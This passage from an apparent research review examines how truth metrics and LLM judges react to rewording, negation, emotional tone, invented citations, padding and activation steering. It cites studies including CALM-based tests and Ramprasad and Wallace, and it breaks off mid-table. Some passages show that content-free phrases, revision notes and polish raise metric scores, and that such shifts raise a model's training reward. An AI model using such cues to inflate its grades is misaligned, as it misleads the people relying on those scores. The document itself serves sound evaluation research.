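| Model | Excess per 100 verdicts | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
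| Tev1 | 21 | 17 to 25 | Bias |
| Solar Decide | 8 | 4 to 12 | Unclear |
| Jev | 2 | 0 to 4 | No bias |

Without a minimum size, nearly every excess would count as a bias. Across the eight typed decision models and the eleven tests in which the verdict should stay the same, 81 of 88 excesses were statistically significant, but only 43 met the stricter rule. Several of these models repeat nearly every verdict when rerun, so even a few changes after a rewrite are unlikely to be chance. The team chose the tolerance of 5 in 100 and also reports results for 2 and 10.

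The "unclear" category is needed because noise can hide a bias, so a report that counted only confirmed biases would favour inconsistent judges. Solar Decide had the fewest confirmed biases of the eight judges, three in twelve tests. But it changed about one in ten verdicts when the team repeated prompts drawn from preference datasets, and this widened its intervals so much that seven other tests were unclear.

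The correction for repetition also changed how the two kinds of judge compared. The median typed decision model looked better than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests by robustness rate, but in only three by excess flip rate, because much of the LLM judges' apparent sensitivity was noise.

One of the twelve tests is a sensitivity test, so an unchanged verdict counts as a failure, unlike in the other eleven. The rewrite replaces the reasoning in the better answer with nonsense but keeps the final result, and the judge should now prefer the other answer. The score is E = RR − (1 − CR). Subtracting 1 − CR allows for cases in which the judge did react to the nonsense but chance changed the verdict back.

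### What CALM's pairs measure

CALM's tests are preference tests, even those on questions with definite answers. For its "fact-related" set, GPT-4-Turbo wrote two responses to each mathematics or science question. Both had to be correct and complete, but one had to be less clear and coherent. In one example, a magazine costs half as much as a $4 book, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine. The better response works through the prices to get $1 for the pen. The worse one gives the same answer in slang ("the pen's a dollar, dude").

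A truth metric should mark both the clear response and the slangy one correct. If a judge switches from the clear response to the slangy one after a rewrite, the rewrite has outweighed a difference in clarity, but the judge has not mistaken a false answer for a true one. The rewrite may have given the judge a good reason to switch. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that an emotional tone can make an answer less clear, so we cannot tell from their data how much of the judge's reaction was to tone alone. The remaining tests use pairs from preference datasets, where "accuracy" means agreeing with a label for the better response. The scoring method works equally well for truth metrics, but the measured biases may not apply to them. A direct test of a truth metric would use the same repetitions and intervals on single answers, some true and some false.

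### Shifts in a continuous score

Many truth metrics return a number, such as GPT-judge's probability that an answer is true. For these, the tester can measure movement that never changes a verdict. If p is the score on the original, p′ the score when the original is sent again, and p̂ the score on the rewrite, then

mean shift = average of (p̂ − p)

noise floor = average of |p′ − p|

The sign of the mean shift shows whether the metric rewards or penalises the change. Upward and downward shifts can cancel, so the mean can be near zero even when individual scores shift. The mean absolute shift captures this movement and is easier to compare with the noise floor.

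Flip rates can miss many shifts in probability. For the median typed decision model, the noise floor was only 0.003. In the tests of answer order, claimed majorities, citations and emotional tone, the probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts without changing the verdict. These shifts don't matter if only the verdict is used. But if the score is used as a training reward, every upward shift increases the model's reward, even when the verdict stays the same.

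Scores also help explain why flip rates vary between sets of items. Across most of the tests, Lukassen and colleagues found that 30% of verdicts changed when the model had given its original choice a probability below 0.6, compared with 3% when the probability was above 0.9. A set with many close calls will therefore produce a higher flip rate than a set of obvious truths and falsehoods, even with the same metric and the same kind of rewrite. Testers comparing metrics should use the same items for each and include difficult ones, because an easy set can make a biased metric look robust.

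### Where to put the cue

A cue is the feature that a rewrite adds or changes, such as a citation or an angry tone. The cue has to appear on both right and wrong answers, as in the Declaration example, because a penalty for the cue may not show up on wrong answers, and a reward for it may not show up on right ones.

Pairwise tests have the same problem. If a judge already ranks the right answer higher, adding a cue it penalizes to the wrong answer only widens the gap, so the verdict stays the same and the judge looks robust. Adding that cue to the right answer can flip the verdict. A cue the judge rewards can flip the verdict only when it is added to the wrong answer.

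An invariance score can depend on which response gets the cue. CALM added padding only to the worse response. With padding there, the median 2026 LLM judge kept 98% of its verdicts, but it kept only 86% when Lukassen and colleagues padded the better response instead. A badly placed cue can even make a bias look like an improvement. Fake citations on the worse response raised the median typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 81%, but on the better response they lowered it to 41%. The models were avoiding citations, which led them to the better response when the worse one had the citations.

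The order of the responses can mislead in the same way. CALM's released data always puts the better response first, so a judge that favours the first response would look accurate. Lukassen and colleagues put the better response first in half the items and second in the other half.

A test also needs a control for the effect of adding any text. CALM includes notes that give an assistant a social identity, for example by calling it female or a refugee. Lukassen and colleagues added a neutral note that called the assistant a software engineer. The median excess was 3 per 100 for the identity notes and 4 for the neutral one, so the identities had no visible effect beyond the effect of adding a note. *Jagged Judges* (2026) adds a random string of 64 characters to the end of the judge's instructions as a control. For a truth metric, a tester could add "I am certain that" to one copy of a claim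 and "The answer is that" to another. If both additions change the verdict equally often, the stated certainty is probably not the cause.

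## Do truth metrics give the same verdict when a claim is reworded?

If a metric works partly by matching words, its score can change when a claim is reworded. The risk is clearest for source-consistency metrics. Faithful summaries tend to share words with their source, so a metric could do well on a benchmark by measuring that overlap. It would then give a lower score to a faithful summary that used different words.

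Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a small neural network to predict from such surface features whether human annotators had judged a summary consistent with its source. The network received only six features, such as how many word pairs and names the summary shares with the source and how much shorter the summary is, and never checked a claim. They then ran the network on new summaries and labeled each one easy if the network was right and fairly confident, hard if it was wrong and fairly confident, and medium if it was unsure. They concluded from the easy group that even recent benchmarks contain errors detectable from surface features.

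All six metrics in the study had their highest AUC on the easy summaries. AUC is the probability that a metric scores a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one, and 0.5 is chance. Outside the easy group, AUC fell sharply for SummaC-Conv and for QuestEval, which generates questions and compares answers. On the medium summaries, it fell less for UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which are models trained for this kind of scoring, and for ChatGPT-DA, a prompt that asks GPT-4o-mini to score consistency. These four also did poorly on the hard summaries.

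Reliance on surface features would produce this pattern, but so could errors in the human labels. The hard group contains the summaries on which the network confidently disagreed with the human label, so mislabelled summaries will tend to end up there, and a perfect metric would appear to fail on them. A stronger test changes the wording of a summary without changing its facts.

### Rewording compared with correcting

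Ramprasad and Wallace ran such a test on summaries that annotators had marked as inconsistent with the source. Each summary came with a minimal human correction. A GPT-4 model also reworded the uncorrected summary by paraphrasing it, swapping in synonyms, and simplifying or reordering its sentences, among other changes. A good metric should give the correction a higher score than the uncorrected summary, and give the reworded versions the same score as the uncorrected summary. The gain from the correction also helps show how much a shift from rewording matters. A shift of 0.05 after a paraphrase matters little if fixing the error adds 0.40, but a great deal if it adds only 0.05.

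Neither QuestEval nor SummaC-Conv gave meaningfully higher scores to the corrected summaries. Scores from SummaC-Conv, UniEval and AlignScore changed a lot after harmless edits, and some metrics' scores changed more after a surface edit than after a real correction. Only ChatGPT-DA consistently scored the corrected summaries higher while staying fairly steady under the other edits.

Every summary in this test contained an error, so the test could show when a metric wrongly accepted a summary but not when it wrongly rejected one. Testing for wrong rejections would require making the same edits to faithful summaries.

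Adding text, which is not rewording, produced some of the largest score increases. When the model added an irrelevant sentence from the source to a faulty summary, most metrics raised the score about as much as they did for a real correction, or more. Ramprasad and Wallace then appended phrases that carry no information about the topic, such as "The document discusses". This raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by roughly 0.10 to 0.15 on average, while ChatGPT-DA's scores hardly changed. A few examples, which they picked for their large effects, suggest that the combined score is close to the average of the scores for the claim and the phrase, which is shown in the last column.

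| Metric | Claim alone | Phrase alone | Claim and phrase | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the combined score matches the average, so the claim itself seems to have scored the same as before, with the phrase raising the result only through averaging. If the score is meant to be the share of supported sentences, a true extra sentence should raise it, but a fragment that makes no claim should not count. If users read the score as a sign that the summary contains no errors, the rise misleads them in both cases. Using the lowest sentence score instead of the average would prevent this rise. AlignScore and SummaC-Conv scores rose by more than averaging explains, so the phrase probably also changed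 how these metrics scored the claim.

### Seven rewrites of long summaries

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) applied similar edits to summaries of much longer texts. They used 260 human-written summaries of science-fiction stories, 351 of European Court of Human Rights judgments, and 100 long human-written answers based on computer science papers. The six metrics were MiniCheck, UniEval, AlignScore, two versions of SummaC, and BARTScore, which measures how probable a language model finds the summary's exact words given the source.

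GPT-4o rewrote each summary in seven ways. Four of these are rewordings: paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms, simplifying sentences and using a less varied vocabulary. Two others are not rewordings, because adding a sentence from the source adds a claim and shortening the summary can drop claims. One shortened story summary, for example, leaves out the two torches, the rotten grass mats and the foul smell that leads the hero to the prisoners. The seventh rewrite adds negations meant to keep the summary logically equivalent to the original, and it needs to be considered separately.

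The legal summaries produced the largest shifts. The table gives each metric's average score on them.

| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Synonyms | Simplified | Less varied vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
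| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Paraphrasing cut AlignScore's average score by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv's by 0.12, and nearly halved BARTScore's. MiniCheck's average never changed by more than 0.01. On the stories and the scientific answers, none of the four rewordings changed any metric's average by more than 0.04.

Those small shifts are weaker evidence of stability than they seem, because the scores had little room to fall. BARTScore gave the original stories and scientific answers an average of only 0.03, and both versions of SummaC and AlignScore gave them between 0.13 and 0.23. These scores are far too low, since human-written summaries should mostly be faithful.

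Averages can also hide changes in individual scores. SummaC-ZS's average rose by only 0.01 when GPT-4o paraphrased the legal summaries, but Mujahid and colleagues found that it was the second least stable metric on legal text, after AlignScore, by mean absolute shift across all seven rewrites. By the same measure, MiniCheck was among the three least stable metrics on the stories, although its average moved by at most 0.03 under every rewrite except negation. Negation accounts for some of this instability, but MiniCheck's steady averages under the other rewrites don't establish that its individual scores were steady.

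The experiment included no corrected or deliberately faulty summaries, so we can't tell whether AlignScore's fall of 0.14 is larger than the fall a real error would cause. Mujahid and colleagues also compared scores without setting a passing threshold, so there are no flip rates.

### Why rewording moves a score

BARTScore's drop is the easiest to explain because the score depends on the probability of the summary's exact words, so an accurate but less predictable synonym lowers it. Legal writing probably makes this worse, because a judgment uses fixed terms that a summary would normally repeat.

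For the other metrics, part of the cause may lie in the search for evidence. Most of them cannot read a whole judgment at once, so Mujahid and colleagues scored each summary sentence s against K short passages from the source:

sentence score = max over the K passages of M(s, passage)

summary score = average of the sentence scores

A program chose the passages given to M, the metric under test. It turned every sentence into an embedding and picked the source sentences closest to s, along with their neighbours. Rewording s changes its embedding, which can change the passages. Suppose the source states that "the Board consisted mainly of servicemen". A summary that repeats "Board" and "servicemen" will probably lead the program to this sentence, but one that says "soldiers dominated the panel" may lead it to a passage about military service. M would then correctly find no support in that passage,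 but the whole procedure would give the wrong answer.

MiniCheck avoided this problem because it received the full document in the rewording tests. In a separate test on the original legal summaries, it averaged 0.47 when it saw only single source sentences, 0.53 with one neighbouring sentence on each side, 0.60 with two and 0.84 with the full document. Its stability may therefore come from better access to evidence, a better model or both. Running it on the reworded summaries with retrieved passages would separate the two explanations.

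Splitting a sentence can also change its score. If a long sentence makes five claims and the source supports four, a strict metric gives the whole sentence 0. Splitting it into five short sentences raises the average to 0.8 without changing any claim. This may be why simplification raised the scores from AlignScore and both versions of SummaC on legal text, where the original sentences average about 40 tokens, compared with 22 in the story summaries. A metric that extracts individual claims before checking them should be less affected, provided it extracts the same claims from both versions.

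### Negation

Negation appears to be the most serious weakness in both studies, but the evidence is much stronger in one. Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck and UniEval often lowered their scores when a summary was reworded with a negation that preserved its meaning. In their example, the original summary says that the author "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day", and the rewrite says that the author "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought". The two versions make essentially the same claim, so a large drop in score would be an error. One possible cause is that many contradictory pairs in a metric's training data differ by a "not", which would train the metric to treat the word itself as a sign of contradiction.

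The drops in the long-document study were larger. The table shows the average scores before and after negation. The last row gives the share of rewritten sentences that an entailment model flagged as contradicting the original summary.

| Metric | Legal | Science fiction | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 → 0.40 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.19 |
| UniEval | 0.82 → 0.39 | 0.68 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.32 |
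| AlignScore | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.21 → 0.20 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 → 0.22 | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.18 → 0.13 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.22 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.02 |
| Sentences flagged | 56% | 68% | 54% |

The same check flagged at most 3.4% of sentences for the four rewordings. Mujahid and colleagues argue that the high rates for negation are expected, because a sentence can look contradictory on its own while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. Their own example makes this hard to accept, because nothing elsewhere in the rewritten summary restores the original claims. In the original, data-driven solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics, usually from large datasets. In the rewrite, the solvers "do not learn from observations", and the datasets are small. The rewrite also changes the claim that ensuring reliable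 performance remains unsolved to the claim that ensuring unreliable performance remains solved.

If the flagged sentences are false, a good metric should produce roughly the large drops seen here. Making 56% of the sentences in a fully supported summary false should lower its average sentence score by 56%, and on legal text the MiniCheck and UniEval scores each fell by 52%. The faulty metrics would then be those whose scores barely moved, including AlignScore, whose average rose slightly on the stories even though the check flagged 68% of the sentences. But the entailment model may also misclassify negations, so these results don't show which metrics handle negation badly until people have checked the rewrites.

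### LLM judges

LLM judges have looked steadier. In Ramprasad and Wallace's test, ChatGPT-DA was somewhat sensitive to negation, but its scores otherwise changed little under harmless edits. However, steadiness doesn't show that a judge is checking the source, because a judge that learned in training that a claim is true will probably give the same verdict in any wording, whether or not the source supports the claim.

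Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether a judge model scores summaries only against the source, using facts from Wikipedia and source documents altered to contradict them. With ordinary sources, the judge scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the source contradicted what the model had probably learned in training, the rate rose to 3.1%, because the judge sometimes scored a true summary above one that matched the source. The rate is still low, but a test that only rewords well-known facts would miss the problem.

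*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested whether rewording affects judges that find mistakes in reasoning. Each judge read a 30-step record of an AI agent playing a text-based household game and had to name the step where the agent went wrong. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, paraphrased the agent's reasoning at the faulty step and, as a control, at the step before it. In a human review of 60 pairs, 56 had the same meaning and four differed slightly. The results cover 285 records, and changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

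| Judge | Reworded step | Same answer | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Faulty step | 241 | 12 | 16 | +1.40 |
| GPT-4.1 | Step before | 248 | 15 | 10 | −1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Faulty step | 239 | 10 | 11 | +0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Step before | 239 | 11 | 10 | −0.35 |

None of the changes in accuracy is distinguishable from zero. For GPT-4.1's accuracy at identifying the faulty step, the 95% interval for the change runs from −2.15 to +4.91 points. But GPT-4.1 named a different step in 44 of the 285 records (15.4%). In 28 of these, its answer changed between right and wrong, and in the other 16 it changed from one wrong step to another.

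Rewording the faulty step seems to have changed the judges' answers little more than rewording a neighbouring step did, which was the control condition. GPT-4.1 changed 44 answers when the faulty step was reworded and 37 in the control, and Claude Sonnet 5 changed 46 in both. Neither condition repeated the original text unchanged, so the changes could be noise between runs, or the judges could be sensitive to rewording anywhere in the record.

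The paraphrases were also too mild to test how much the judges depend on wording. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step separately, using only the words and word pairs in it. It found the faulty step in all 285 original records and, without retraining, in 273 (96%) of the paraphrased ones. A judge could therefore rely heavily on telltale words and still pass this test. A stricter test would keep paraphrasing until the word-based classifier failed before comparing the judge's answers.

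In a better-known check on TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues paraphrased the benchmark's questions and found that the models' truthfulness scores did not change substantially. This makes it less likely that the models' low scores depended on particular phrasings. But the models wrote new answers to the paraphrased questions, so the check doesn't show whether a metric would give the same verdict on one answer in two wordings.

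### Truth probes

Rewording a claim changes the activations that a truth probe uses, so the probe's verdict may change even when the model interprets both versions correctly. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu et al., 2026) tested this with five paraphrases of each answer across the 817 TruthfulQA questions. No question appeared in both the training and test data. The AUC on unseen paraphrases was 0.926, within the range of 0.80 to 0.97 that probes on 11 models reached in the main experiment. Activations for paraphrases of one answer were also much closer to each other than to those for other answers. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe does not simply detect how plausible an answer sounds, but the test can't rule that out because a paraphrase of a plausible-sounding answer usually sounds plausible too.

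A steady AUC does not guarantee steady verdicts either, because AUC depends only on how the probe ranks the answers. If paraphrasing lowered every score by 0.2, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but every answer that had scored between 0.5 and 0.7 would fall below a threshold of 0.5.

Changing the dataset lowered the probes' performance far more than paraphrasing did. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other question sets, the average AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fourth set, HaluEval, most of the probes scored well below chance, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. New probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98, which shows that the activations did contain the relevant information. Training on several datasets at once raised the average on the first three sets to between 0.73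 and 0.91 for the larger models.

A probe can therefore fall to near chance without any rewording, which makes some alarming results hard to interpret. If a probe is trained on one set of statements and tested on paraphrases of statements from another, a fall in AUC from near 1 to near 0.5 could come entirely from the change of dataset. The tester needs results for both the familiar and the new dataset, each in the original wording and in paraphrase. The effect of paraphrasing is the difference between the two wordings within the same dataset. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* reports that true and false statements become harder to separate as their form moves further from the model's training text, which is a reason to test more than light paraphrases.

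## Do tone, polish and citations change the verdict?

Presentation affects people's judgments of truth, and many truth metrics learn from those judgments. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested 229 students on 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", shown in colours that were easy or difficult to read against a white background. The students judged statements in the harder colours (green, yellow and light blue) true about as often as expected by chance, and statements in the easier colours (red and blue) true more often. People seem to take ease of reading as a sign of truth, though the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

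If annotators accept well-presented falsehoods even slightly too often, a metric trained on their labels, such as Lin and colleagues' GPT-judge, will learn to do the same. Checking the metric against more of their labels won't reveal the problem. Annotators who look up each claim should be less vulnerable than students guessing about obscure cities. But Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Guiming Chen and others in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and LLM judges.

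People tend to reward both polish and citations. Recent LLM judges also reward some signs of polish, but they penalise invented citations and emotional language.

### Emotional tone

For CALM's tone test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to 150 mathematics and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. One angry answer about the prices of two cars begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and reaches the correct total of $160. Lukassen and colleagues gave judges pairs of answers in which one had such a tone, and separate pairs in which one had an invented citation. The table shows the percentage of times the judges chose the better answer.

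| Judge | No tone | Tone on better | Tone on worse | No citation | Citation on better | Citation on worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median typed decision model | 99 | 42 | 100 | 66 | 41 | 81 |
| Median 2026 LLM judge | 97 | 30 | 99 | 67 | 31 | 89 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99 | 38 | 99 | 62 | 48 | 75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 | 71 | 82 | 59 | 65 | 47 |

Adding an emotional tone to the better answer cut the median typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The median 2026 LLM judge fell further, and GPT-6.1 Sol went from 94% to 18%. LLM judges have not become less sensitive to tone since 2024. The excess flip rate was 17 per 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 30 for GPT-4o and between 29 and 38 for the five 2026 judges. These rates combine tests with the tone on the better answer and tests with it on the worse one. For the newer judges, adding the tone to the worse answer changed almost no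 verdicts, so the rate for the better answer alone is about twice as high.

The median 2026 LLM judge kept 56% of its verdicts when the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, but only 20% to 25% when it was made to sound sad, angry or fearful. Noise explains very few of these changed verdicts, because all five 2026 judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts on the same dataset when nothing had changed.

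The judges in this test chose the better of two correct answers, and helpfulness was one of the criteria. CALM's prompt tells judges to disregard the answers' order and length and the assistants' names, but it doesn't mention tone, so a judge that marks down an answer for insulting the user is arguably following its instructions.

The rewrites may also have made some answers harder to follow. Whether a verdict flipped depended far more on the prompt than on the judge. When one 2026 LLM judge changed its verdict on a prompt, another changed its verdict on the same prompt 81% of the time, compared with 10% when the first had not. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that either some pairs are difficult for every model or some rewrites changed more than the tone. If a rewrite's exclamations made the reasoning harder to follow, the judges may have been right to switch. But the same pattern would appear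 if all the judges penalized strong emotion and some rewrites were more emotional than others.

Human ratings could help show whether tone or clarity changes the verdict. People would rate the clarity of each answer before and after the rewrite, and the tester would keep only the pairs with equal ratings. If the judges still changed their verdicts as often on those pairs, tone would be the likely cause. If most of the changes disappeared, the original test had mainly measured clarity.

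### Invented citations

In the citation test, the median 2026 LLM judge favoured answers without a citation. It chose the better answer 67% of the time when neither answer had a citation, 89% when the worse answer had one and 31% when the better answer did. The typed decision models showed the same pattern, although a citation on the better answer hardly affected Clef Flash (61% to 57%). Favouring the uncited answer is the opposite of authority bias, which Ye and colleagues defined as giving extra credit to a statement because of its supposed source. Of the 15 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the answer with the citation.

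Avoiding these citations may not be a mistake. GPT-4-Turbo invented all of them, and some are hard to believe. The answer to one question, about the last step in a young bird's life, is that it leaves its nest. In the added quotation, Nelson Mandela repeats this answer word for word in a 1994 interview about independence and growth. A careful reader would trust the answer less because of it.

How a metric should react also depends on what it grades. An invented citation adds a false claim about the source, so a metric that scores the share of supported claims should give a lower score. A metric that grades only the final answer should keep its verdict, because the answer is still that the bird leaves its nest.

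A citation or an emotional tone on the better answer flipped even verdicts that the typed decision models were confident in, while most cues in the study mainly flipped verdicts they were already unsure of. A distrustful judge could reasonably use a suspicious citation to decide between two similar answers, but it is harder to justify letting the citation override a clear difference in quality. These flips also weaken the safeguard of accepting confident verdicts and sending uncertain ones to a second judge, because many of the changes caused by tone and citations would never reach the second judge.

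A test with real sources could show whether judges are detecting fabrication or penalising citations in general. The tester would make three versions of a true answer: one citing a real source that supports it, one citing a real source on another subject, and one citing an invented source. If only the invented source lowered the score, the judge would probably be detecting fabrication, but if the supporting source lowered it too, the judge would be biased against citations. The tester should also add irrelevant and invented sources to false answers, to find out whether a citation can make a judge accept a falsehood.

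A higher score for the answer with the supporting source is not necessarily a bias. When a judge can't otherwise determine whether an answer is correct, a real source that supports it is good reason to raise the score, whereas tone provides no evidence about the answer.

### Scores for single answers

Comparing two answers can exaggerate a small effect. If a judge would otherwise rate two correct answers almost equally, a slight bias against one answer's tone can decide the verdict. Grading answers one at a time avoids this.

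Xu and colleagues collected 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, and had seven judges score answers one at a time on a scale from 1 to 10. They altered each answer with cues meant to raise or lower its score. The table shows the average score changes for one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the unaltered answers an average of 5.84.

| Change to the answer | All nine benchmarks | TruthfulQA |
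|---|---|---|
| More neutral, scholarly wording | +0.17 | +0.34 |
| Note that the answer is carefully revised | +0.78 | +0.55 |
| Academic-style citation meant to raise the score | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| Citation meant to lower the score | −0.79 | −1.03 |
| Tone meant to lower the score | −0.07 | −0.11 |

The note about revision had a much larger effect than the scholarly wording, even though it didn't change the answer. An author can add such a note to any answer, true or false, so it isn't evidence of whether the answer is true. Actual polish had a smaller effect, though the rise of 0.34 on TruthfulQA is well above the sampling error of about 0.07 for a single benchmark.

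Polish can matter more when a model compares two answers. Lukassen and colleagues cite an experiment by Li, Miao, Krishnan and Padman on Jev, one of the typed decision models. Jev's accuracy fell by 8.8 points when the experimenters wrote the worse answer more elaborately, although Jev did not generally prefer the longer answer.

The negative tone hardly affected Llama-3.1-8B's scores, but it had a much larger effect in CALM. If the two answers being compared in CALM were nearly equal, a small penalty for tone would look large. The two studies also used different rewrites and different judges, which may explain part of the gap. A result from one small, older model is not enough to show that tone is harmless when judges grade single answers.

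The citation results are easier to reconcile. Even the citation designed to help had almost no benefit on average. The negative version caused a drop of about one point on MMLU, TruthfulQA, PubMedQA and GPQA, which all depend heavily on factual knowledge, but only 0.41 points on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. This fits the idea that the judge treats a citation as evidence about the answer's reliability. A judge can check arithmetic without a source, so a doubtful source should matter less there. The fit is imperfect, because the drop was also about one point on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes.

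All seven judges lowered their scores in response to the negative cues, which also included unfavourable majorities and author descriptions. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. The positive cues had little effect overall, so a tester who used only those would miss most of these judges' sensitivity to presentation.

These scores still measure general quality, so a drop of one point doesn't mean that the judge considers the answer false.

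### What happens inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for the effects of these cues in the activations of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. For each answer, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt in every layer, then subtracted the activations for the original answer from those for the altered one. For each type of cue, the differences in a late layer lay mostly along three to five directions, where a direction is a pattern of change across all the activations.

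This allowed them to imitate a cue without changing the text. If h is the list of activations in one layer, v the main direction for a cue and α the strength of the change, the new activations are

h′ = h + αv

Xu and colleagues tried adding and subtracting v with three of the negative cues. Adding v while the judge graded an unaltered answer lowered the score, much as the cue itself had. Subtracting v while it graded an altered answer brought the score back close to its original level. As a control, they added random directions of the same size, which had at most a tenth of the effect, so an arbitrary disturbance of the activations would probably not have done the same.

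The direction for one cue also partly worked for another, with less than half the effect of the matching direction but about three to four times that of a random one. The cues therefore seem to affect the score through mechanisms that are partly shared and partly specific to each cue.

These experiments show that changing the activations along v is enough to change the score. Xu and colleagues add that v may not be the only route by which a cue affects the judge, or the usual one. They also calculated the directions only from answers with large score changes (the threshold was two points), so the results may not describe weaker effects.

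The activations alone also can't show that a lower score is a mistake. The direction for a citation might represent a general penalty for references or a sign that the source looks invented. Repeating the experiment with real sources would help here too. If real and invented sources moved the activations along the same direction and lowered the score equally, the judge would not be usefully distinguishing between them.

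A judge's activations can also encode a cue that doesn't change its score. A classifier using the activations could tell original answers from negatively altered ones almost perfectly (an AUC of about 0.97). Predicting which answers would lose at least one point was harder. A simple linear model reached an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks not used in its training, compared with 0.63 for a language model given only the text. Users could flag unreliable scores with the linear model, but only with access to the judge's activations, which commercial providers rarely offer.

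### Do judges that reason first resist style better?

A judge that works out the answer before giving a verdict should depend less on how a response looks. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared three small Qwen 3 models with reasoning mode on and off. The models chose between two responses from RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on reasoning problems and from 60% to 79% on a set of difficult comparisons, some of which set correctness against style. On the difficult set, the smallest model stayed below the 50% expected from guessing (45% without reasoning and 47% with it), so reasoning did not make up for a lack of ability.

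They then added irrelevant cues to the prompts and measured how consistent the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts were. The table shows the results, in per cent, for four types of added text.

| Added text | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A majority prefers one answer | 86.6 | 91.8 |
| The author is a named AI model or a human expert | 91.2 | 93.2 |
| The author belongs to a social group | 87.8 | 93.2 |
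| An unrelated sentence about the author | 89.2 | 93.8 |

Reasoning improved every result, including those for swapped and padded answers, but most of the improvement may come from steadier verdicts in general rather than resistance to particular cues. The unrelated sentence can serve as a control for the effect of adding any text. Without reasoning, the claimed majority lowered consistency by 2.6 points more than the unrelated sentence did, and with reasoning, still by 2.0 points more. Both modes also used random sampling, so some of the gain could come from verdicts varying less from run to run.

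Jayarao and colleagues did not test tone or citations, and the CALM results for these cues are less encouraging. Two of the five 2026 LLM judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoned at a low setting before answering. For tone, their excess flip rates were 38 and 31 per 100, compared with 29 to 35 for the other three judges. For citations on the better answer, their rates were 29 and 35, compared with 26 to 31.

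This comparison is imperfect because the judges differ in many other ways and all five wrote a short explanation before the verdict. The typed decision models, which write no text, were about as sensitive to tone, with excess rates of 24 to 39. Two of them, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are modified versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the five LLM judges. When the better answer had an emotional tone, they chose it 41% and 42% of the time, while Qwen3.8-27B, which explained its verdicts, chose it 27% of the time. The two modified models' extra training could have caused the difference, but there is no sign that writing an explanation helped. Xu and colleagues likewise found that negative cues lowered scores whether or not the prompt asked the judge to reason step by step.

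The type of question may explain why reasoning helped in one study and not in the others. When one response contains an error, working through the problem can expose it. In CALM's tone test, both answers are correct, so there is no error to find, and a reasoning judge may just produce better arguments for preferring the polite answer. Reasoning could therefore help a truth metric more than the CALM results suggest. A tester could check this by having the same model grade true and false answers one at a time, in plain and emotional versions, with reasoning on and off.

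## Do longer answers score as more truthful?

A longer answer can get a different truth score for several reasons. A judge may react to length itself, rewarding or penalizing an answer for filler. The scoring formula may depend on the number of words or claims, so the score can change even when the metric assesses every claim correctly. Longer answers may also contain more errors, since each extra claim could be wrong, and a good metric should then give them a lower score. Simply comparing the scores of long and short answers doesn't separate these effects.

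### Padding in preference tests

A test of how a judge reacts to length has to add words without adding claims. For CALM's padding test, GPT-4-Turbo expanded answers to mathematics and science questions with sentences meant to be relevant but redundant. The padded solution to a problem about a pen begins "The magazine, interestingly enough, is priced at exactly half the cost of the book".

Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer in one test and the better answer in another. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the answer after it was padded.

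| Judge | Padding on worse answer | Padding on better answer |
|---|---|---|
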